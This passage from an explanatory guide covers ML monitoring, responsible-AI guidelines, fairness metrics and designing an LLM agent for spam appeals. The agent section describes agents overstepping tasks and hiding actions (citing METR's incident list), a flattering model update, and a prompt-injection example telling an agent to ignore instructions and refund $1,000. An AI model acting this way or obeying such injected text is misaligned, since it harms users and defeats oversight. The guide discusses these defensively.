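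Rule 35 covers a related problem. A radically different ranking shows people different items, and so changes the data that the next model will learn from. Zinkevich suggests three ways of favouring what the model has already seen:

- penalise features that apply to many searches more heavily than features specific to a few;
- allow only positive weights, so that any good feature beats an unknown one;
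- leave out features that describe only the item, such as an app's total downloads.

Without the last precaution, someone who searches for a bird-watching app may be offered Angry Birds, and may even download it.

These remedies could worsen the problem in Rule 28, since the model hasn't seen new items. Rule 18 helps a little by recommending features from other contexts. For example, the company could use the number of people who have shared a new channel in private messages. But Zinkevich describes no equivalent of the filter's held-out traffic for ranking systems. A team could create one by reserving one place in some lists for a randomly chosen new item and accepting a few wasted recommendations.

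### Detecting silent failures

Once the filter handles all the traffic, the team needs to know when it gets worse. The ML Test Score has seven monitoring tests, which the team might apply as follows.

| What to monitor | Example for the filter |
|---|---|
| Changes in data sources | The accounts team announces a change from days to hours |
| Inputs that break the schema | The share of messages with no account age rises |
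| Differences between training and serving features | The two message counts disagree |
| Age of the model and its data | The nightly table hasn't changed for two days |
| Numerical stability | A weight becomes infinite during training |
| Speed and memory use | Scoring a message takes twice as long as last month |
| Quality of live predictions | The filter would have blocked less of the held-out spam |

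The first test depends more on people than on software. Breck and colleagues tell teams to read announcements from every data source they use and to make sure each source's owners know who uses it. Otherwise, a change to a source can alter a feature's meaning without producing values unusual enough to trigger an alert.

Under Rule 8, the faster a model goes stale, the more closely the team should watch it. Most advertising systems need daily updates to handle new advertisements, while leaving Google Play's search model without updates can do harm in under a month. How fast a model goes stale also depends on its features. Some Google Plus models recognised individual posts and needed much more frequent updates than those that didn't. A spam filter that recognises specific web addresses will probably go stale faster than one that only counts links.

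Breck and colleagues recommend recording the model's age at every stage of the pipeline, so that the team can see where an update has stalled. Models that rarely change carry a different risk, because if the one engineer who retrains a model by hand each year leaves, nobody else may be able to do it, even with careful instructions.

Zinkevich's Rule 10 is to watch for silent failures. A table at Google Play once went six months without an update, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Zinkevich explains that when a table stops updating, the learning system adjusts and its quality declines only gradually. An alert for sudden drops would probably miss this, but a check on the table's age would catch it within days. Zinkevich also describes a feature whose coverage falls from 90% of examples to 60%, which a daily count would reveal.

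Such failures still happen. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One participant described a data-processing step that wrongly excluded a quarter of the data. The participant thought it took the team a few months to notice.

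A team needs labels to measure prediction quality directly, but the labels may arrive late or never. For instance, people report spam only after they open their messages. Breck and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of live inputs.

With those labels, the team can also check calibration. If the filter's spam probabilities for 10,000 held-out messages add up to 500 but labellers find 650 spam messages, the filter is underestimating spam. Good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful. If 5% of messages were spam, a filter that gave every message a 5% probability would be calibrated overall but would block nothing.

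Without labels, teams watch for changes in the inputs or predictions, known as drift. Drift is easy to detect but hard to interpret. On New Year's Eve, the messaging service will carry many short, nearly identical greetings from people writing to everyone they know, which resembles a spam campaign. A participant in Leest and colleagues' study said that metrics "naturally go up or down". The participant's team had seen its model retrain on data from a temporary event and perform worse once the event was over.

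Every check also produces false alarms. If the team checks 50 features every hour and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 12 a day and soon start ignoring them. Yan recommends prioritizing alerts that are usually right and concern serious harm to customers. One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by requiring several signals to change together, such as a feature's share of missing values and the model's predictions. If false alarms in the two signals were independent and each had a 1% chance, the filter's team would get a combined false alarm about every eight days. But this method would probably have missed Google Play's old table, since the predictions there never changed suddenly. Slow failures need their own checks, such as fixed limits on the age of data.

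### What teams do in practice

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom said they monitored their live systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined methods.

Of the respondents, 44% took one or two days to find and fix a problem, and about 40% took three or more. If the filter wrongly blocked 3% of legitimate messages instead of 2% for three days, users would lose another 28,500 messages. Respondents who described their difficulties mentioned choosing metrics, setting alert thresholds and coping with false alarms.

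The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and 35% of respondents lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole. Even so, about three-quarters of respondents who monitored had encountered problems in live systems, compared with under half of those who didn't. Monitoring is unlikely to cause the problems, so people who don't monitor probably notice fewer of them, though they may also run simpler systems.

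In six of the seven focus group sessions, teams tracked their models' predictions, but teams in only two systematically checked the source data. At the end of the pipeline, teams often found faults that had started in another team's system. One participant described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing errors to a configuration change. The company recorded such changes, but nobody had connected the records to the alerts. In two sessions, teams had automatically generated maps of how data flowed through their pipelines, and one of these teams found a faulty step almost at once.

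Much of the checking was informal. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose colleagues told the team whenever they saw unexpected output. Some teams left a small share of cases untouched to see what would happen without the model, much as Rule 34 recommends, while others said that regulation or business risk prevented this. The study is based on what participants reported, with no check of their dashboards or incident records. It also covers few organisations. The number given in the conclusion is seven, but two of the groups came from the same bank.

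Published advice gives these teams little help. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies, including 100 academic publications and 36 other sources such as preprints, company blogs and tool documentation. They describe existing guidelines as "fragmented, incomplete, and often outdated". This is partly because the guidelines differ in scope. Breck and colleagues wrote mainly about models that answer live requests, while O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on experience across Google's parent company, addresses models that make predictions offline.

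The evidence for particular monitoring methods is also limited. About 13% of the studies in the review ran an evaluation in an industrial setting, while 53% used laboratory experiments or similar methods and 24% proposed a solution without evaluating it. One study covered business value and user engagement. A team choosing among the dozens of statistical measures of drift therefore has little evidence about which would detect a real failure. The review did not cover large language models, which need different monitoring.

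### After the alert

Zinkevich and Breck et al. give much more detail on how to detect a fault than on what to do about the people it has affected. Zinkevich, for example, treats spam reports as training labels but has no rule for collecting complaints about wrongly blocked messages. A team in one of the focus groups wanted to collect customer feedback systematically but couldn't, because the product had no place for it.

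The filter is already required to let recipients restore blocked messages and let senders ask for a review. The team can count restored messages and review requests every day and treat a sudden rise in either as an alert. It can also follow Yan's advice to build simple tools that let customer-service staff act on complaints. A staff member who hears from a blocked clinic could then unblock it immediately instead of waiting for an engineer.

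Breck and colleagues say that the usual approaches to incidents apply, with the addition of rolling back the model. With a learned filter, more work remains, because a rollback stops further damage but doesn't deliver the messages already blocked. The team would have to run the old filter on those messages, deliver the ones it accepts, and tell recipients why the messages are late. The team should also consider leaving the affected days out of the training data, since users couldn't report anything the faulty filter blocked.

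Somebody also needs the authority to stop the model. Breck and colleagues want an alert to reach a responder immediately when quality falls below a limit, but they don't say whether that person may switch the model off. In some teams they interviewed, a larger service delivered the model's results, and that service's engineers needed to know whom to contact. The messaging company could allow the engineer on duty to roll back the filter, or replace it with the hand-written rules, without asking anyone. This matters most at night, when the people who would normally decide are asleep. Turning the filter back on could require approval from the product's owner.

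Retiring models gets even less attention. Zinkevich's Rule 22 covers deleting unused features, but neither he nor Breck and colleagues have a rule for retiring a whole model. Machine Learning at Scale's *How Uber continuously deploys Machine learning models at scale?* reports that Uber requires engineers to give every model an expiry date, and its system automatically retires any model that has passed that date and is no longer in use. This clears away forgotten models and frees memory. It wouldn't remove an outdated model that was still in use, such as a spam filter whose scores another team used to order people's contact lists.

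## Checking for unfairness and harm with companies' responsible-AI guidelines

A filter can pass its tests, run without faults and still harm people. It might wrongly block far more messages in one language than in another, or keep a patient from learning that a clinic has moved an appointment. None of Zinkevich's 43 rules is about fairness, and only one of the 28 tests in the ML Test Score compares groups of users to check for unfairness. Large technology companies cover these problems in separate responsible-AI guidelines.

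### Principles, requirements and advice

The guidelines mix principles (aims), requirements (steps that staff have to complete), and design advice (suggested ways of doing something).

Google's *Our AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It covers fairness in part of one sentence, where Google commits to using design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "avoid unfair bias". A team reading this would not learn which groups to compare or how large a difference between them is acceptable.

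Until February 2025, Google's principles were more specific. They named characteristics that needed particular care, such as race, gender, income and religious belief, and admitted that fair and unfair bias are not always simple to tell apart and that the distinction varies between cultures. Google also ruled out four kinds of application: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google had removed this section.

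In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that other bodies had published common standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Google now weighs likely benefits against foreseeable risks and relies on human oversight to keep projects in line with international law and human rights. A smaller change matters more for a product like the spam filter. The old principles promised opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", while the new ones mention only feedback.

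According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), experts use the principles to guide their reviews of AI launches, and a forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. The principles therefore have some influence inside the company, but outsiders can't tell from them what would make a product fail its review.

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* is just as general. Its six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability, and the first reads "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Microsoft also has a more detailed document for its staff, the Responsible AI Standard. The second version, published in June 2022, divides the principles into 17 goals and gives most of them numbered requirements (Microsoft, 2022). It lists recommended tools and methods separately, so a team can tell which steps are required.

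Microsoft has since reorganised the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for third-party AI applications that it deploys. The requirements below come from the 2022 version, and their current wording may differ.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, writes its responsible-AI advice mainly for customers who build on its services. It names eight dimensions of responsible AI: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Its AI Service Cards describe the intended uses and limits of particular services, and its SageMaker Clarify tool calculates measures of bias. Customers can ignore this advice, although a separate Responsible AI Policy forbids some uses of the services.

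| Document | Kind | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles | Principles | Google's staff, through launch reviews |
| Microsoft's six principles | Principles | Microsoft's staff, through the Standard |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | Requirements, plus recommendations | Microsoft's product teams |
| Amazon Web Services' guidance | Advice | Nobody |

### Assessing the impact before development

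The Standard requires an impact assessment for every AI system. The team completes it early, usually while defining the product, and needs the reviewers' approval before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

Microsoft (2022) published the form as a template. In it, the team describes the system and its intended uses, lists everyone who might benefit or suffer, and works out what would happen if the system failed or somebody misused it. The team then matches each possible harm with a goal in the Standard or an idea for reducing the harm.

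In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) describes an invented hospital system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay. The team lists every use it can imagine and sorts the uses into three groups. Allocating beds is an intended use. An insurer refusing to pay for a stay that exceeds the prediction is an unsupported use, which the team neither designed nor tested for. Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse. The messaging company could sort the uses of its filter the same way. Blocking spam is intended, but ordering people's contact lists by spam score would be unsupported.

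The list of people includes those who never use the product. Microsoft took this distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders from Value Sensitive Design, a method for bringing human values into technical design. For the filter, part of the list might look like this:

| Who | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Less spam | Misses an invitation |
| Legitimate sender | Messages stand out more | The filter blocks a message without telling them |
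| Clinic outside the service | Patients trust its messages | Its reminders don't arrive |
| Patient | Fewer fake medical offers | Misses an appointment |

The team would therefore identify the clinic and the patient before writing any code, whereas Google PAIR's guidebook advises teams to look for such people after launch.

Some systems need a further review by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A team has to report a "Sensitive Use" if the system's use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The filter might count as one, because it could block a job offer or a message from a hospital. But almost any messaging product could do that, so the team would have to use its judgement.

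Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of products and features that use generative AI. These counts show that the programme is large, but not how often a review changed a product. In one of the company's case studies, a team testing the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested pictures of children. The team made the safety filter more sensitive, knowing this would also block some harmless images, because it considered the risk to children more serious.

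### From a principle to evidence

Microsoft's principle that AI should treat all people fairly leads to three goals. Goal F1 requires similar quality of service for different demographic groups. F2 covers the allocation of resources and opportunities in areas such as lending, jobs and housing, and F3 covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups. F1 is the most relevant to the spam filter. Suppose the team worries about people who write in a minority language. Its records might contain the following invented figures.

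| Step under Goal F1 | What a reviewer could inspect |
|---|---|
| Identify groups at risk of worse service | A list of languages, with the reason for including each |
| Check that the data includes them | The language supplies 3% of messages but 1% of training examples |
| Define the evaluation | The share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked, by language |
| Set release criteria | At most 3% in any language, and a gap of at most one percentage point |
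| Evaluate the system | 2% in the main language, 3.5% in the minority language |
| Reconsider the design | More training examples reduce the 3.5% to 2.6% |
| Explain remaining differences | The minority language has more very short messages |
| Record the results | Both sets of results, and a plan to repeat the test monthly |
| Inform customers | A note on any language that may still miss the criteria |

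A reviewer can check each of these records, ask for the test messages and recalculate the 2.6%, none of which would be possible with the principle alone.

The team still chooses the groups, the measure and the limits, though. With limits of 5% and two points, the first version of the filter would have passed. Goal F1 also sets no minimum sample size, so a team could test its one-point limit on too few messages to tell whether the filter meets it.

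Missing a target under F1 does not necessarily stop a release either. The team has to reconsider the design, document any justifiable reasons for the gap, and tell customers about differences that may exceed its target. If the system later stops meeting a target, the team must agree with its reviewers on a plan to close the gap. The Standard therefore requires staff to follow and record a procedure, but lets the team and its reviewers decide how much unfairness is tolerable.

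### Designing for mistakes

In its goals on human oversight, intelligibility and failures, the Standard recommends using Microsoft's Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction to design the product itself. Amershi, who also led the study of Microsoft's software teams, published the 18 guidelines with colleagues in 2019, and 49 design practitioners tried them out on 20 popular products. The guidelines follow the order in which someone gets to know a product.

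| Stage | Number | Examples of guidelines | Application to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | Make clear what the system can do and how well | Tell users that it sometimes blocks legitimate messages |
| During use | 4 | Time services by context; mitigate social biases | Don't interrupt a call to report a blocked message |
| When the system is wrong | 5 | Support efficient correction; make clear why it acted | Let recipients restore a message with one tap |
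| Over time | 7 | Learn from behaviour; notify users about changes | Announce an update that makes the filter stricter |

More than a quarter of the guidelines deal with what happens when the system is wrong, a subject on which the engineering rule sets offer little guidance. These guidelines help a recipient who can open a folder of blocked messages, but they are less useful to the clinic, which has no screen where the filter's decisions could be explained.

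A team may also have good reason not to follow a guideline fully. If the company explains exactly why its filter blocked a message, spammers will use the explanation to rewrite their messages. The company could give recipients a general reason, such as "many people reported this sender", and keep the details for staff who handle reviews.

### Fourteen practices from European principles

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission also published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021), in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, objected that such guidelines "do not specify actions" for the people who build the systems. They searched academic papers, policy documents and other published material, selected 13 relevant articles, drew 14 practices from them, and added these to the SE4ML catalogue.

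| European requirement | Practices |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Use interpretable models where possible; decide trade-offs through an established team process |
| Technical robustness and safety | Assure application security; perform risk assessments |
| Privacy and data governance | Use privacy-preserving techniques |
| Transparency | Establish responsible-AI values; inform users that the product uses machine learning; explain results to them; provide safe channels for raising concerns |
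| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Test training data for social bias; keep discriminatory attributes out of the features; assess and manage bias between subgroups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None directly |
| Accountability | Provide audit trails; have the application audited |

Some of these are ordinary engineering tasks, such as keeping forbidden attributes out of the features, which the ML Test Score also covers. Others are hardly more concrete than the requirements they came from. For example, "Establish responsible AI values" is itself an instruction to write principles. Six of the 14 concern governance, so an engineering team can't complete them alone.

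Teams also need to take care when combining the fairness practices. If the filter's team keeps each sender's nationality out of the features, the model may still infer it from the language or the country code of a phone number. To check, the team has to compare results by nationality, so it has to collect the attribute that the model is not supposed to use. It could store nationality separately and use it only for testing, but it would then have more sensitive data to protect.

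SE-ML ranks 13 of the 14 practices as advanced and the one on trade-offs as medium. Its catalogue now includes a practice on using the most efficient models, which may partly fill the environmental gap.

### Reporting results in a model card

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is roughly the counterpart of a datasheet for a dataset. The card has nine parts: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

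A model card differs from ordinary technical documentation in its factors and quantitative analyses. Factors are things that may affect the model's performance, such as a person's age, the language or the type of camera. The analyses report results for each factor and for combinations of factors. The filter might work well for older people and for speakers of a minority language, but badly for older speakers of that language.

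A card for the filter could state that its purpose is to block spam between private users, that it works less well on messages under five words, and that nobody should use its scores to suspend accounts. It could also give the share of legitimate messages the filter blocks in each language, with the number of test messages. Another team at the company would see from the card that the filter is not intended for ordering contact lists.

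Google publishes model cards for its models. Microsoft has extended the idea to whole products, because a safe model can become unsafe in an application that gives it access to someone's email. Microsoft had published 20 cards for applications and platforms by its 2026 report. But a card is only as informative as the measures its writers choose, and measures of fairness can contradict one another.

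### When measures of fairness conflict

Suppose two groups of people each send 10,000 messages through the service. Spam makes up 5% of the first group's messages and 1% of the second's. The filter blocks 75% of the spam and 2% of the legitimate messages in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 500 | 100 |
| Legitimate messages | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Spam blocked | 375 | 75 |
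| Legitimate messages blocked | 190 | 198 |
| All messages blocked | 565 (5.7%) | 273 (2.7%) |
| Share of blocked messages that are innocent | 34% | 73% |

A legitimate message has the same 2% chance of being blocked in either group, so by that measure the filter is fair. But a blocked message from the second group is much more likely to be legitimate. If moderators concluded from a block that the sender was a spammer, they would be wrong about a third of the time in the first group and nearly three-quarters of the time in the second.

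Better engineering can reduce these errors, but usually can't make all the measures equal. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its messages that are spam, t the share of spam blocked, and f the share of legitimate messages blocked. Among the blocked messages,

innocent messages ÷ spam messages = (f ÷ t) × (1 − p) ÷ p.

If t and f are the same for both groups, only the last part differs. It is 19 for the first group (0.95 ÷ 0.05) and 99 for the second (0.99 ÷ 0.01). If the filter catches some spam, the ratios can then be equal only when the groups have the same base rate or f is zero. In a real filter f is above zero, so when base rates differ, at least one of the three measures must differ too.

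The same conflict affects probability scores. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which Serban and colleagues cite. Suppose the filter's scores are calibrated in each group, so that they average 5% in the first and 1% in the second. Suppose also that spam gets the same average score, a, in both groups, and that legitimate messages get the same average score, b. Then

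0.05a + 0.95b = 0.05 and 0.01a + 0.99b = 0.01.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − b = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a must be 1 and b must be 0, so the filter would have to be certain and correct about every message.

The team could make the innocent shares equal by using a higher blocking threshold for the second group. Suppose the filter then blocks 50% of that group's spam and 0.25% of its legitimate messages. It would block 50 spam messages and about 25 legitimate ones, so about a third of the blocked messages would be innocent, as in the first group. The change would let through 25 more spam messages and about 173 more legitimate ones, which many people would consider worthwhile. But a legitimate sender in the first group would now be eight times as likely to be blocked as one in the second. The service would also need to know which group each sender belongs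 to, and for some groups, treating people differently on that basis may be illegal.

Base rates can also be misleading. If recipients report harmless messages from the first group more readily because they distrust its members, some of the 500 "spam" messages are legitimate. All the figures in the table would then be wrong, and equalising any of them would not correct the prejudice in the labels.

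The guidelines offer little help in choosing between the measures. Google's commitment to avoid unfair bias is compatible with any of them, and under Goal F1, Microsoft's teams choose their own. Goal F2 is more specific. Under it, teams limit the difference in the rates at which a system allocates resources or opportunities to groups. If the filter's team borrowed that measure, it would find that the filter blocks 5.7% of all the first group's messages and 2.7% of the second's, so the first group would look worse off. Depending on the measure, the same filter can appear fair, unfair to the second group or unfair to the first.

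Microsoft also acknowledges that when reducing the differences between groups seems to make the system perform worse overall, it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs", and advises the team to consult its attorney. Amazon's Clarify calculates many measures and leaves the customer to pick one. The SE4ML practice of deciding trade-offs through a team process at least makes somebody responsible for the decision, but doesn't give them a criterion for making it.

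### Are the guidelines too abstract?

Researchers and practitioners often complain that responsible-AI guidance is too abstract to act on. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) collects this criticism, along with complaints that ideas such as fairness and transparency are inherently subjective, that the guidance often has little input from commercial practice, and that it mostly reflects Western views.

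One team could equalise the share of legitimate messages that are blocked across the two groups of senders, while another could equalise the share of blocked messages that are legitimate. Both could say that they had avoided unfair bias, so the principle doesn't help a team choose between the two measures.

One argument for broad principles is that a large company has to cover very different products. Comparing the share of legitimate messages blocked across groups makes sense for a spam filter, but it is little help with an image generator whose pictures of doctors all show men. The groups at risk also differ from place to place. Caste may matter for a product in India but be missing from a list drawn up in California, so Microsoft has good reason to make teams identify groups based on where they will release the system. Broad principles also last longer. Microsoft has kept its principles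 through the arrival of generative AI and agents while rewriting the requirements that implement them. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes core requirements that always apply and others for particular scenarios, which the company can change as risks change.

This is a good defence of general principles, but a company should still give its teams something more specific. Google's principles can fairly be called too abstract when a team has nothing else to work from. That criticism applies less to Microsoft's Standard, which specifies the steps and the records in detail and is vague mainly about the hardest choice. A team that gets an attorney's advice on that choice may learn what is lawful and still not know what is fair.

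A company could add guidance for each type of product without imposing one measure on all of them. For message filters, it might have teams compare the share of legitimate messages blocked in each group, because that is an innocent sender's risk of being blocked. It could also require teams to report what share of blocked messages were legitimate whenever staff use a block as evidence against someone. The team would then know that its filter treats legitimate senders in the two groups alike, and that nobody should suspend an account in the second group because of a single block.

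## Building on large language models and agents

Under the filter's requirement, any sender can ask for a review of a blocked message and get an answer within two days. Suppose 2,000 senders a day ask for one, including clinics, schools and many spammers. At three minutes each, staff would spend 100 hours a day on these appeals, so the messaging company considers using an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. The agent would read each appeal, look up the blocked message and the sender's history, and release the message, uphold the block or pass the case to a person.

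### What changes when someone else trains the model

The company would rent the model, so its team would have no features to design or weights to train. If the agent made mistakes, the team could change the agent's instructions, the information it receives, or its tools, or switch to a different model.

The agent's output is also open-ended. The team can compare the filter's single number with a label, but the agent writes a reply, which can be polite and fluent and still give the wrong reason for a block. The agent may also decide the same appeal differently if it arrives twice.

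The team chooses when to retrain its filter, but not when the supplier releases a new version of the language model or withdraws an old one. An update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users could make the agent too willing to grant appeals.

Finally, the agent's actions have side effects. If it releases a fraudulent message and the recipient sends money, the team can't undo the harm by correcting the decision.

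### The main guides

The newest of the main guides, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, dates from January 2026 and covers testing. An eval is a repeatable test of a language model or agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, first published in April 2025, covers design, from choosing a model to handing a case to a person. Anthropic published *Building effective agents* in December 2024 and has updated it since. Both companies have published other material, such as a February 2026 guide to governed agents listed on OpenAI's *Agents* page.

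Like Zinkevich's rules, these guides are based on experience. Anthropic draws on its own agents and its work with dozens of teams, and OpenAI draws on its customers' products. Neither guide compares teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't. Both companies sell access to models, so they have a reason to encourage elaborate systems that make many calls. Their advice to start small is easier to believe because it goes against that interest. The independent software developer Simon Willison calls Anthropic's warning about unnecessary complexity "sensible".

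### Starting with one call

According to Anthropic, a single call to a model is usually enough for many applications, if the prompt includes relevant documents and some examples. For an appeal, an ordinary program could fetch the blocked message and the sender's history, add a few past decisions, and ask the model whether to release the message, uphold the block or pass the case on. The program would carry out the choice, and the model would have no tools with which to do anything else.

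Anthropic recommends adding steps only when they demonstrably improve results. It distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the possible steps, from agents, in which the model chooses them. Its guide describes five kinds of workflow.

| Workflow | How it works | Possible use for appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output | Decide the case, then write the reply |
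| Routing | A classifier picks a specialised prompt | Handle clinics and private senders differently |
| Parallelisation | Several calls run at the same time | Three calls judge a message and the majority wins |
| Orchestrator and workers | One call divides up the task for others | Split a complaint about many messages |
| Evaluator and optimiser | One call criticises another's drafts | Rewrite a reply until it is clear |

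An agent is more suitable when nobody can predict the steps. For example, if a clinic complains that none of its reminders arrive, finding the cause may require checking its registration, several old appeals and a recent change of phone number. But an agent costs more, and an early mistake can lead to others. Anthropic recommends extensive testing in an isolated environment and mentions stopping conditions such as a maximum number of steps.

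OpenAI recommends agents for work that involves difficult judgements, unmanageable sets of rules or a lot of free text. It suggests building the prototype with the most capable model available, then trying smaller models to see whether their results are acceptable. If a prototype with a small model gets 30% of appeals wrong, the team can't easily tell whether the model or the instructions caused the errors. This advice is compatible with Anthropic's, since the program around a powerful model can still be simple. OpenAI also recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before dividing the work among several.

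### Designing tools and limiting permissions

When Anthropic built an agent for fixing software bugs, it spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. After the model changed folders, it made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The appeals team could similarly design its release tool to accept only an appeal number and look up the message itself, so the agent couldn't release the wrong one.

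OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk by whether it can change anything, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The appeals team might start with these ratings.

| Tool | Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message under appeal | Low | No access to other messages |
| Reply to the sender | Medium | A check for private information |
| Release one message | Medium | A scan for known fraud |
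| Exempt a sender from the filter | High | A person's approval |

The safeguard in the first row matters because a read-only tool can still do harm. An agent with access to every message could quote a patient's private messages in a reply to a stranger.

Spammers will also write appeals that try to control the agent. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. It recommends several layers of guardrails, including classifiers for unsafe requests, fixed rules such as blocklists, and checks on the agent's output, together with ordinary access controls. In OpenAI's own toolkit, guardrails run alongside the agent by default and interrupt it if they detect a violation. This saves time, but an agent might release a message before the check finishes, so the appeals team should make the release tool wait for the check.

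OpenAI says a person should step in when an agent has failed too many times or is about to take a risky action, and that risky actions should require approval until confidence in the agent grows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The list can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it is a good reason to enforce limits in the tools as well as in the instructions. For example, no message from a spammer can make an agent exempt a sender if the agent lacks permission to do so.

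### Building evals from real failures

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams can find these in bug reports, support requests and the checks they already make by hand. Each attempt at a task is called a trial, and the logic that scores it is called a grader.

The appeals team might begin with 50 cases that staff have already decided. The set should include rejected appeals as well as granted ones, because an agent that released every message would get full marks if all the appeals had been granted. Anthropic had to balance its web search tests in the same way, with some questions that needed a search and others that the model should answer from what it already knew.

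Two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good task. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove the task is possible. If a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is probably broken.

The grader should check what the agent achieved. An agent may tell a clinic that its reminder is on its way while the message is still blocked, so the grader has to check the message store. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designers didn't expect. But some steps matter in themselves: the refund agent in Anthropic's example must verify the customer's identity, and the appeals agent should fail if it tries to open messages unrelated to the case.

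Fifty tasks give a rough estimate of an agent's true success rate. If the agent passes 45, the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%. Anthropic considers small sets sufficient early in development because changes then have large effects, but says mature agents may need larger and harder sets. When the agent reliably passes a task that used to be difficult, the team can move that task to a regression suite. The pass rate on this suite should stay close to 100%, so a drop can reveal that a later change has broken something.

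The team should also log every step. Anthropic calls the complete record of a trial a transcript, which includes the model's output, reasoning and tool calls. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic employee who was about to report a substantial improvement in a newer model. The transcripts showed that the newer model tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Once the employee fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

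### How often an agent succeeds every time

Suppose the agent decides 90% of appeals correctly. A clinic that appeals five times in a month needs five correct decisions. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting them is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. The same calculation applies to a single appeal with five steps, if each step has a 90% chance of success and the agent can't recover from a mistake. To get all five right 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 97.9% on each.

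Anthropic describes two measures for repeated attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. With a success rate of p per attempt, pass^k is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For an agent with a 90% success rate, pass^k is about 35% over ten attempts, while pass@k is nearly 100%.

| Attempts | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
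|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.999% |
| 10 | 35% | Almost 100% |

Anthropic considers pass@k useful when one success is enough, as when a programmer can try several fixes and keep one that works. Brooker (2026), who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, is more critical of the measure in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. His criticism is right for the appeals agent, because a clinic gets one answer and can't choose the best of five.

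The 59% figure also depends on how the failures are distributed. If every appeal has a 90% chance of success, the agent will get a given appeal right five times in a row 59% of the time. If the agent instead always succeeds on 90% of appeals and always fails on the rest, perhaps because they are in a language it handles badly, its average is still 90%, but it gets 90% of appeals right all five times. Trying again doesn't help the people who sent the other 10%.

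The team can find out which pattern it has by running each task several times. If the failures are random, it can make three calls, at three times the cost, and take the majority decision. If the calls' errors were independent, this would raise the success rate from 90% to 97.2%, and the chance of five correct decisions to about 87%. If the agent always fails on the same appeals, voting will repeat the error. The team then needs better instructions, or a rule that sends those appeals to a person.

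### Checking graders against people

Code can check whether a message is still blocked, but not whether a reply explains the decision clearly. Teams often use another language model to grade the reply's clarity. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and with models where necessary, and having people check the model graders.

To check a model grader, the team has experienced staff grade a sample of, say, 200 replies without seeing the model's grades, then compares the two sets of grades.

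| | Staff accept | Staff reject |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 176 | 12 |
| Model rejects | 4 | 8 |

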